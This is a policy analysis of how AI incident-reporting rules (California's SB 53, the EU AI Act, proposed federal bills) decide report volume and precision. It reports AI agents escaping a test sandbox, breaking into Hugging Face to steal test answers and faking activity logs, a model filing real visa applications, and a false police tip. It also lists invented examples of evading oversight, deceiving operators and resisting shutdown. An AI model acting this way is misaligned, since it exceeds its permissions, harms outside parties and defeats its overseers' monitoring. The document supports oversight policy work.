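# Report volume and signal-to-noise when AI incident reports are triggered by model behavior

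## Why the wording of an AI incident decides how many reports arrive

An incident reporting duty legally requires an organization to tell an outside body, usually a government agency, when a defined kind of event occurs. US hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration, and makers of medical devices must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (Wei and Heim, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025). Agencies use the reports to trace causes, to spot trends and sometimes to punish. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) distinguishes mandatory reporting from voluntary reporting, where an agency or professional body invites reports without requiring them, and from citizen reporting, where journalists, watchdog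 groups and members of the public report what they have seen. A company that ignores a mandatory duty may face legal consequences, so its lawyers have good reason to read the definition of a reportable event closely.

In AI, these reporting duties are recent and narrow. The EU's AI Act contains one, and a few US states impose them on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, as defined in each law. According to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, published in September 2026, no broad US rule requires developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet led to concrete harm. A federal bill, which its sponsor calls a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would require companies to report dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight.

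### Harm triggers and behavior triggers

Under a harm trigger, a company must report an event only once injury, damage or another listed harm has occurred, while under a behavior trigger it must report what the model did, whether or not harm followed. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent running a chemical plant's ventilation switches off a gas alarm that keeps interrupting its work. If gas then leaks and a worker falls ill, the developer must report under either trigger. If a technician notices the silent alarm ten minutes later, turns it back on and nobody breathes any gas, the developer must report only under a behavior trigger.

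The AI Act uses a harm trigger. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), a "serious incident" under the Act must have led to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law defines a "critical safety incident" in four clauses, three of which depend on harm and one on a model deceiving its developer. New York has adopted the same term.

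NIST, NSA and CISA, the US federal agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, use a purer behavior trigger in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They define a "control incident" as an occurrence in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. As Hoefer points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the definition applies even if no one outside the developer is affected.

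Single words in such a definition greatly change the number of reports. "Uninstructed" excludes cases in which an attacker steered the model, for example by planting commands in text that the model reads, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. "Significant" has to exclude far more. The agencies list unauthorized financial transactions among their examples of control incidents, and Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had asked it only to check prices. Without "significant", that purchase would start to look like a reportable event.

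The number of reports also depends on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at the peak of one episode. Counting the whole pattern as one incident would yield one report, counting each image would yield about 6,700 an hour, and counting only single images that did severe harm might yield none.

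Exemptions in a definition also affect what companies report. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key, according to Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### Precursors, near misses and quirks

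A behavior trigger is meant to catch precursors, which are events that reveal a fault or tendency that could later cause a catastrophe. A benign quirk, such as the eggs, is odd or unwanted model behavior from which a regulator learns little or nothing about catastrophic risk.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses and precursors overlap, but each can occur without the other. An agent that almost pays an invoice twice has had a near miss, but the event gives no information about the risk of catastrophe. A model that deletes the log of its own actions inside a sealed test environment has not had a near miss, because it can't hurt anyone there, but the event may well be a precursor. The federal guidance also defines a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Since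 a control incident need not hurt anybody, a control near-miss can be two steps away from harm, and a duty to report control near-misses would cover those more distant events too.

It is hard to tell a precursor from a quirk even when the facts are known. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Hoefer thinks the episode looks much like a control incident as the federal agencies define it, while a harm trigger would have required no report. The facts don't settle whether the model tends to turn to real systems when practice ones fail, which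 could matter a great deal if the next form is a payment order, or whether somebody just set up the test badly.

Four more terms describe how well a rule performs. A false alarm is a report that does not describe a precursor. A miss is a precursor that nobody reports, or that nobody recognizes when it is reported. Sensitivity is the share of all precursors that a rule causes companies to report. Precision, which measures signal-to-noise, is the share of reports that describe precursors.

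### Two worries, and who holds them

A broad duty may bring a regulator more reports of harmless oddities than it can handle. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that overly inclusive criteria in other fields "risk drowning signal in noise". They name no field where this happened, so the claim needs testing against actual cases. They propose starting with a tightly defined set of harms, reviewing the incoming reports in aggregate, and revising the criteria as new risks appear.

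The same authors also want criteria broad enough to cover risks that nobody foresaw, yet tailored enough to keep risk assessment manageable. These goals conflict. A regulator that receives only reports of listed harms will not see the harmless-looking behavior that should have led it to expand the list. As a partial solution, Bommasani and colleagues propose adding voluntary reports from users and having agencies search for gaps on their own initiative. But users do not see what a model does during a company's internal tests, which is where the visa applications came from.

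Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine safety-critical industries, similarly argue that thresholds should capture all or most of the new hazards from which people can learn, but should not be so low that reports of doubtful use inundate the system. Hospital figures suggest how quickly the volume could rise. In one study they cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none; another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. At that upper ratio, an agency that receives ten harm reports a year could expect as many as 3,000 more if it also asked for near misses. Wei and Heim make the comparison with AI only conditionally, and rightly so, since hospital wards and language models fail in different ways. Penalties for failing to report could increase the number further by encouraging defensive filing, in which people report doubtful cases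 mainly to avoid the penalty.

Gomez and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a narrow duty will let the early signs of a disaster go unreported. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident deserves international attention and applied them to ten incidents, asking at which step each would have raised an alarm and on what evidence. They object to duties that wait for confirmed harm mainly because a developer may see the dangerous act but not its result. For example, a model might help a user toward a chemical or biological weapon, or someone might copy out the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Any harm would occur outside the developer's systems, and the developer might never hear of it.

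They would therefore require reports before harm occurs where there is little time to intervene, where severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and where no single actor can see both the risk and the damage. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which even a single case of smallpox automatically triggers a duty to notify. The smallpox rule also shows that a trigger can come well before a catastrophe and still produce few reports, provided the event is rare and easy to identify.

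Ten chosen incidents can show that a definition excludes some precursors, but not how many real precursors it excludes. The eight criteria also excluded an alleged ricin plot that the paper's own list labels a near miss, even though they include a near-miss test.

Sidhu and colleagues compare proposals and laws by the legal scope of reporting. They place the AI Act, which requires reports only of serious incidents, at one end, and a 2025 paper by Dixon and Frase at the other. Dixon and Frase argue for mandatory reporting of near misses and of all incidents, whatever their severity. A wider scope may burden both companies and authorities, particularly if people must review each report by hand. Supporters reply that harms which look trivial one at a time can become severe in aggregate, and that nobody will see the aggregate unless the small cases are reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI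 Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, also recommends mandatory near-miss reporting. Its leading example is the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials said the breach fell short of the state's reporting threshold.

Few people in this debate deny that near misses are worth collecting. The disagreement is over whether reporting them should be mandatory. One supporter of a federal incident database told Bloomberg Government that she would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but keep near-miss reports voluntary. Wei and Heim observe that near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary.

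### What rarity does to precision

An example with invented numbers helps show how much noise a sensible rule should produce. Suppose frontier developers together observe 10,000 odd model behaviors in a year, and 20 of them are precursors.

Suppose also that a legislature can choose among three rules. The first requires companies to report every odd behavior. The second is a harm trigger that happens to catch 2 of the 20 precursors and nothing else. The third is a filter, meaning a behavior trigger with some test of seriousness attached. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so companies report 90% of the precursors and 1% of the 9,980 other behaviors. The false-alarm rate differs from the share of reports that are false, and confusing the two is the most common mistake with such figures.

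| Rule (invented figures) | Reports a year | Precursors reported | Precursors unreported | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 10,000 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0.2% |
| Harm trigger | 2 | 2 | 18 | 10% | 100% |
| Filter | about 118 | 18 | 2 | 90% | about 15% |

The filter's row works out as follows. It catches 90% of 20 precursors, which is 18. It also lets through 1% of 9,980 other behaviors, which is about 100. That makes 118 reports, and 18 divided by 118 is about 15%. In general, if *b* is the share of behaviors that are precursors (the base rate), *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

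precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A filter that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless behaviors can still produce reports that are about 85% false alarms, because the base rate of precursors is low. With the same filter, precision would rise to about 65% if 200 of the 10,000 behaviors were precursors, and fall to about 2% if only 2 were. Making the filter perfectly sensitive would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 27%.

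When precursors are rare, any broad rule normally has low precision, so low precision alone does not show that a rule is bad. An agency that finds five false alarms for every real warning may be running a very good system. Nobody yet knows the base rate for AI because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, there is no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

A better way to judge a rule is by how many false alarms it adds for each extra precursor it catches. Moving from the harm trigger to the filter catches 16 more precursors and adds about 100 false alarms, or roughly six per precursor. Moving from the filter to reporting everything catches the last 2 precursors and adds about 9,880 false alarms, or 4,940 per precursor. Six false alarms per precursor is a small burden when the aim is to avert a catastrophe. Whether 4,940 is tolerable depends on how much work it takes to read a report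 and how the reading affects the people who do it.

The table also favors the broadest rule, because it counts a precursor as caught once the report arrives. Someone still has to recognize it during triage, the sorting of incoming reports by urgency and importance before anyone investigates them. Alarm fatigue, meaning slower, weaker or absent responses to alarms after many false ones, makes this harder. If everything is reported and readers recognize only half of the 20 precursors among 10,000 reports, they find 10. Readers of the filter's 118 reports would find more than that by recognizing just 11 of the 18 precursors among them.

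## A narrow trigger: California's law and the Hugging Face breach

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses something close to the harm trigger in that example and adds one narrow behavior trigger. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires frontier developers to report each "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

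*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so a gap in California's wording also exists in the other two states' laws.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

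AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law, lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

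The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

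The first three categories are harm triggers. They should produce very little noise, because a company can usually tell whether someone has died. They also exclude some alarming events. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been harmed, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under the first category. If a developer loses control of a model for a week and nobody is hurt, the third category doesn't apply.

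The fourth category is the law's only behavior trigger, and each of its conditions keeps out a different sort of quirk.

| Condition in the fourth category | Invented example of what it keeps out |
|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques | An agent openly buys something that nobody ordered |
| The deception targets the developer | A chatbot lies to a shop's customer about a refund |
| It serves to subvert controls or monitoring | A model tells its developer that it proofread a document when it did not |
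| It occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Testers tempt a model to hide a file from them, and it does |
| It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A model disguises a skipped step in a spreadsheet so that a monitor will not flag it |

The exemption for evaluations probably removes the most reports. Developers run tests that try to provoke bad behavior, and without the exemption, each test that provoked deception could require a report. A company that had to report every deception it found would also have some reason to look for it less. The last condition removes most of the remaining reports, since it ties the behavior to harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

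The legislature made the law this narrow on purpose. California State Assembly's *SB 53* (2025), a committee analysis from the month the governor signed the bill, lists the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. The analysis describes the aim of the reporting mechanism as dealing with potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes, but after this change only the fourth category can trigger a report before anyone is harmed.

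### The breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or to attack another company.

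Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for an August legislative hearing. The agents broke into parts of the company's live production systems and reached accounts on several other online services. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported in September that around 1,200 agents had found a board where they left messages for one another, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

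Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's testing. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so even a much broader definition of an incident would have brought the state a report only after the intrusion had been stopped.

Much of the detail comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which investigated with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. METR covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. METR also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had responded. The fullest public account therefore does not establish what OpenAI knew and when.

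After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. Publishing one incident appears to have led to the discovery of three more, which is much of what supporters of early reporting hope for.

### The breach against the fourth category

Arnold and Llerena rule out the first three categories because nobody died or suffered bodily injury and the financial harm was limited. They then test the breach against the fourth category under three headings.

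They find that the agents' behavior may count as deception under the law, because the agents bypassed their developer's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether they had tried to hide their actions. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", and a definition based on an AI agent's intentions would be hard to apply.

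Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. METR found in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This looks very much like an attempt to defeat monitoring, though whether it was one depends partly on which logs the agents altered and whether OpenAI's monitors relied on them.

The exemption for evaluations probably doesn't free OpenAI from having to report the breach. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the breach arguably falls outside the exemption.

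They find the last condition the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability does increase the possible consequences of what an agent does, but so do most improvements in AI models, and the breach caused no injuries, let alone mass casualties. However, the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and both appear in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It remains uncertain whether this conduct "demonstrates" a material increase in the risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law gives no baseline from which to measure the increase.

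Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the law makes reporting depend on facts that often can't be known without the investigation a report is supposed to start. These include whether a model really deceived its developer and whether an incident points to greater public risk. The developer must also explain in the report why the incident qualifies, which makes the problem worse. The developer may amend the report later, but that helps only once it has decided that it must file one.

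The dates in this case support them. If OpenAI's 15 days ran from its public disclosure on July 21, they ended on August 5, about three weeks before METR's finding about the logs came out. OpenAI may have known about the logs before the public did.

Requiring every condition to hold at once can exclude many precursors along with the harmless behaviors. In the earlier invented case, 20 of 10,000 odd behaviors were precursors. If each of five conditions held independently for 80% of the precursors and 20% of the other behaviors, all five would hold for 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the precursors and 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of the others. Companies would then report six or seven precursors and about three harmless behaviors. Precision would be excellent, at about 67%, but two-thirds of the precursors would go unreported.

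With only three of the conditions, companies would report about 10 precursors and 80 harmless behaviors, and precision would fall to 11%. The two extra conditions exclude about 21 false alarms for each precursor they exclude. Nobody has measured the real percentages. The true loss of precursors is probably smaller because the real conditions overlap. For example, a model that deceives its developer is often trying to get around some control.

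### What the state said, and what it may have received

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

This is a reasonable defense of how the office applied the law. The legislature had deliberately narrowed the categories to actual harm, and an agency that ignored that requirement would have been rewriting the statute. AI companies lose laptops and fall for phishing emails like other companies do, and the state would learn little about frontier models from reports of such events. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, so they deserve to know which incidents they must report.

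A report would also have added little here. OpenAI had already made the breach public, and KQED reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena say an outsider would instead want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

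The spokesperson's statement is weaker as a defense of the law itself. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident somebody attacks the AI company, but here the company's models attacked somebody else, and a rule could cover the second kind of incident without covering the first. Judging by public cases, such a rule wouldn't have produced many reports: the Hugging Face breach, the three cases at Anthropic, some at Meta, and a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 covered none of the later disclosures either, according to Mission Local. Companies may have kept other cases to themselves, but even several times as many cases would produce a modest number of reports. In August, OpenAI itself called for California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

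Snow also spoke about two weeks before METR's finding about the faked logs came out, so he made his judgment without the strongest public evidence of deception. The fourth category also seems easy to overlook. The California State Assembly background paper for the hearing where he spoke described SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and did not mention deception.

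California has not made public whether it has received any reports under SB 53. Developers submit reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the law exempts them from the state's public-records act. Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated account of the incidents it has reviewed, but the first is not due until January 1, 2027. As of early August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

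That silence does not mean there were no reports, since a developer could have told the state about a deceptive model in confidence. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, so the state may learn of some precursors that way. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that no frontier company's models met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. If the first annual account shows a count of zero, it could mean that nothing qualified, that companies failed to report, or that precursors occurred but fell outside the definition.

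### The notification in Europe

OpenAI also disclosed the breach to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. California's incident law, as the state reads it, did not require OpenAI, a California company, to report the breach.

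The Act's wording makes both halves of their conclusion plausible. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, without California's $1 billion floor, and the July breach compromised a real company's systems. But the Act uses a harm trigger, and Gomez and colleagues find only a partial exception to it, for infringements of fundamental rights. If OpenAI's staff had caught the same agents just after they left the sandbox and before they reached anyone else, the agents would have shown much the same tendency but probably caused none of the listed harms. On that reading, whether a regulator hears about a precursor depends partly on how far the model gets before somebody stops it.

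US officials might still learn from Europe what state law did not require a US company to tell them. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with countries with which they have signed confidentiality agreements.

### A stress test on ten incidents

A single breach cannot show whether such gaps are common. Gomez and colleagues ran a stress test using multiple incidents, which assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, before the breach. They chose their eight criteria from 27 candidates drawn from AI rules, incident databases, and fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. An assessor applies the criteria in a fixed order to decide whether to escalate an incident for international coordination, send an alert, or discard it. Gomez and colleagues then changed details of each incident, such as how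 many countries it affected or what data the developer had, to see when the decision would change.

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation: a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign, the Grok deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two led to alerts. In one, security researchers found an exposed database belonging to a platform for AI agents. In the other, which was the most similar to the Hugging Face breach, a coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. The remaining three were discarded under the criteria: the alleged ricin plot, a military targeting system, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

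These results describe the researchers' own criteria. The researchers compared the EU and California legal definitions with lessons from the exercise, but did not score the definitions on the same ten cases. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary of the work, names three drafting patterns likely to cause under-detection.

One limit is the familiar requirement of confirmed harm, and California's version is even narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They quote SB 53 as covering theft of model weights that results in death, bodily injury or property damage. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter, where it helps determine which employees are protected. The reporting chapter leaves out property damage.

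SB 53 also considers incidents one at a time. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding related incidents together. By contrast, the EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, require firms to aggregate related computer incidents that share a root cause.

The last of the three, an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", is a legal threshold that nobody can test in practice, at least not under time pressure. A developer would first have to identify all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each, and find signs of infringement in its own data. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to test, but they are so high that a breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm could fall well short of both. DORA's thresholds are in between, and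 include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and more than €100,000 in losses.

The full paper adds a fourth pattern, in which rules designed for separate events are used to catch ongoing harms. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. A trigger that counted this as an incident would always be on and so be useless as a warning, while a trigger that ignored it would miss the harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting an abnormal change in the rate instead.

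By these criteria, the Hugging Face breach would probably have been escalated immediately, because loss of developer control is one of the few events that trigger escalation without confirmed harm. SB 53's deception clause has been described as the only trigger in either law that currently works before harm occurs. The breach suggests that this clause shares a problem with the EU's fundamental-rights test, because a developer may be unable to establish "materially increased catastrophic risk" within 15 days, or at all.

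The stress test is informative about misses but shows almost nothing about false alarms. All ten incidents were serious enough to attract attention. None was the kind of harmless oddity that models produce in ordinary use, so the test cannot show how many of those a looser definition would let through. The authors also acknowledge that different assessors might have judged some of the ten incidents differently.

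## A broad trigger: the AI Incident Reporting Act and how often models would set it off

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, has a much broader trigger than California's law. The bill would require developers of the most capable models to tell the Secretary of Commerce when a model tries to escape human control, even if the attempt fails and does no harm. No agency has run a rule like this for AI, so there is no count of reports. Any estimate of report volume has to rely on the bill's wording and on published measurements of how often models misbehave, and those measurements can differ by a factor of 40 for a single model.

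### What developers would have to report

The bill's main clause covers "behavior expressing that the model is attempting to" do any of six things. The examples below are invented and deliberately small.

- "evade human oversight": an agent splits one large purchase into two, so that neither needs a manager's approval
- "deceive evaluators or operators": a coding agent tells the engineer running it that a test passed, when it never ran the test
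- "circumvent safeguards": an agent that can't open a blocked website fetches the same page from an archive
- "resist shutdown or modification": an agent told to stop finishes the file it is editing first
- "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges": an agent finds a password in a shared folder and tries it
- "otherwise undermine the ability of human operators to reliably control the model": an agent floods its own log with useless entries

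A cautious lawyer might report every one of these, because the main clause covers any attempt, however minor. By contrast, a developer would have to report a model's hacking or weapons capabilities only where they could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The word "expressing" may widen the main clause further, since a model that writes out a plan to disable a monitor and then drops the idea has arguably expressed an attempt without making one.

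Even so, the clause has gaps, because it concerns control over the model, not bad conduct in general. Hoefer describes a July 2026 episode in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip misled the police, who were neither the model's evaluators nor its operators, so Anthropic would have had to report it only if the model had also bypassed a safeguard or if the catch-all at the end of the clause applied.

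H.R. 9477 excludes a test result only if it meets three conditions. The behavior must have been "elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", the model must not be in production deployment, and the behavior must be "not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". California, by contrast, exempts deception in any evaluation designed to provoke it. The third condition is in principle a good way to separate quirks from precursors, but developers run these evaluations largely to predict what a model will do in deployment, and they can seldom show that a result doesn't carry over.

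A developer must report within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, but the bill does not require it to look for such activity. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the Philadelphia tip, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, so a seven-day deadline would have expired 79 days after the event. Because the number of reports would depend partly on how hard each company looked, a careful developer could easily appear more dangerous than a careless one.

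Commerce could fine a developer up to $2 million for a violation, and each day of a continuing violation would be a separate offense. A report filed 30 days late could therefore bring fines of up to $60 million, although Commerce would have to consider good-faith efforts to comply. A developer unsure whether to report an incident would have good reason to file, because the bill also has no penalty for trivial reports, exempts reports from public-records laws, and generally bars their use as evidence against the developer that filed them.

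A separate near-miss clause is much narrower. It covers an event that was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk, but was prevented only by luck or by someone outside the developer. It doesn't apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the event. Many blocked attempts therefore fall outside this clause, but the main clause still covers them because it includes attempts, blocked or not.

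Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set "capability or other thresholds" for the models and developers that the law covers. The sponsor's announcement, in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, describes these as "reporting thresholds" meant to avoid unnecessary burden. In the bill's text, however, they determine only which models and developers are covered, so the developer of a covered model would have to report its minor evasions as well as its alarming ones.

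Commerce might soften this through the guidelines it must also issue within 180 days, since the bill tells it to minimize "undue reporting burden". It could try to interpret the main clause as covering only serious activity. But the bill expressly lets the Secretary add new kinds of reportable activity by rulemaking, and it contains no similar power to remove them.

### Broad behavior, or a low bar for seriousness

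California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Within that limit, it described model behavior broadly, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The unrequested egg purchase fits that description, but it would have counted only if it also demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

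The RAISE bill that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 used nearly the same words for the behavior and required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". New York later replaced that definition with the one California uses now. H.R. 9477, by contrast, has a shorter list of behaviors and no test of seriousness.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival federal bill numbered H.R. 9925, copies California's deception clause almost word for word but removes the requirement of death or injury from two other clauses. A developer would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, even if no harm followed. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists "loss of control" without conditions, and the bill doesn't define the phrase. The FRONTIER Act is nearly as broad as H.R. 9477 if the phrase covers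 an agent that ignores one instruction, but it might produce only a handful of reports a year if the phrase is limited to agents that nobody can stop.

| Bill or law | Model behavior covered | Test of seriousness | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Autonomous behavior that no user requested | Demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| RAISE, as first passed | Autonomous behavior that no user requested | Demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
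| H.R. 9477 | Attempts to escape or undermine control | None | 7 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control | None | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | Materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours |
| SB 53 (in force) | Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 (in force) | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | Materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |

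A seriousness test probably reduces the number of reports more than a list of behaviors does. Agents often do things nobody requested, but RAISE's first wording required no report if the developer saw no sign of increased danger. Such a test has the problem that Arnold and Llerena found in California, where a developer must judge the wider risk before anybody has investigated. Under H.R. 9477, developers don't have to make that judgment, and the doubtful cases go to Commerce.

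### Where the bills stand

Neither federal bill has become law. As of July 20, 2026, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page listed H.R. 9477 as introduced on June 25 and referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with one Republican sponsor and no amendments. The FRONTIER Act went to the same committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills might be ready for a floor vote in December.

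By late November its supporters were rewriting it instead. The original text would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including incident reporting, so California could not have answered the Hugging Face breach by widening its own trigger. Representative Lori Trahan's outline of November 19 would let state laws survive if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but as of November 29 nobody had released the new text.

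Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, by the count in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of H.R. 9477, would have to reintroduce the bill as a member of the minority. Rebecca Kern suggests in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards than the current Congress would accept.

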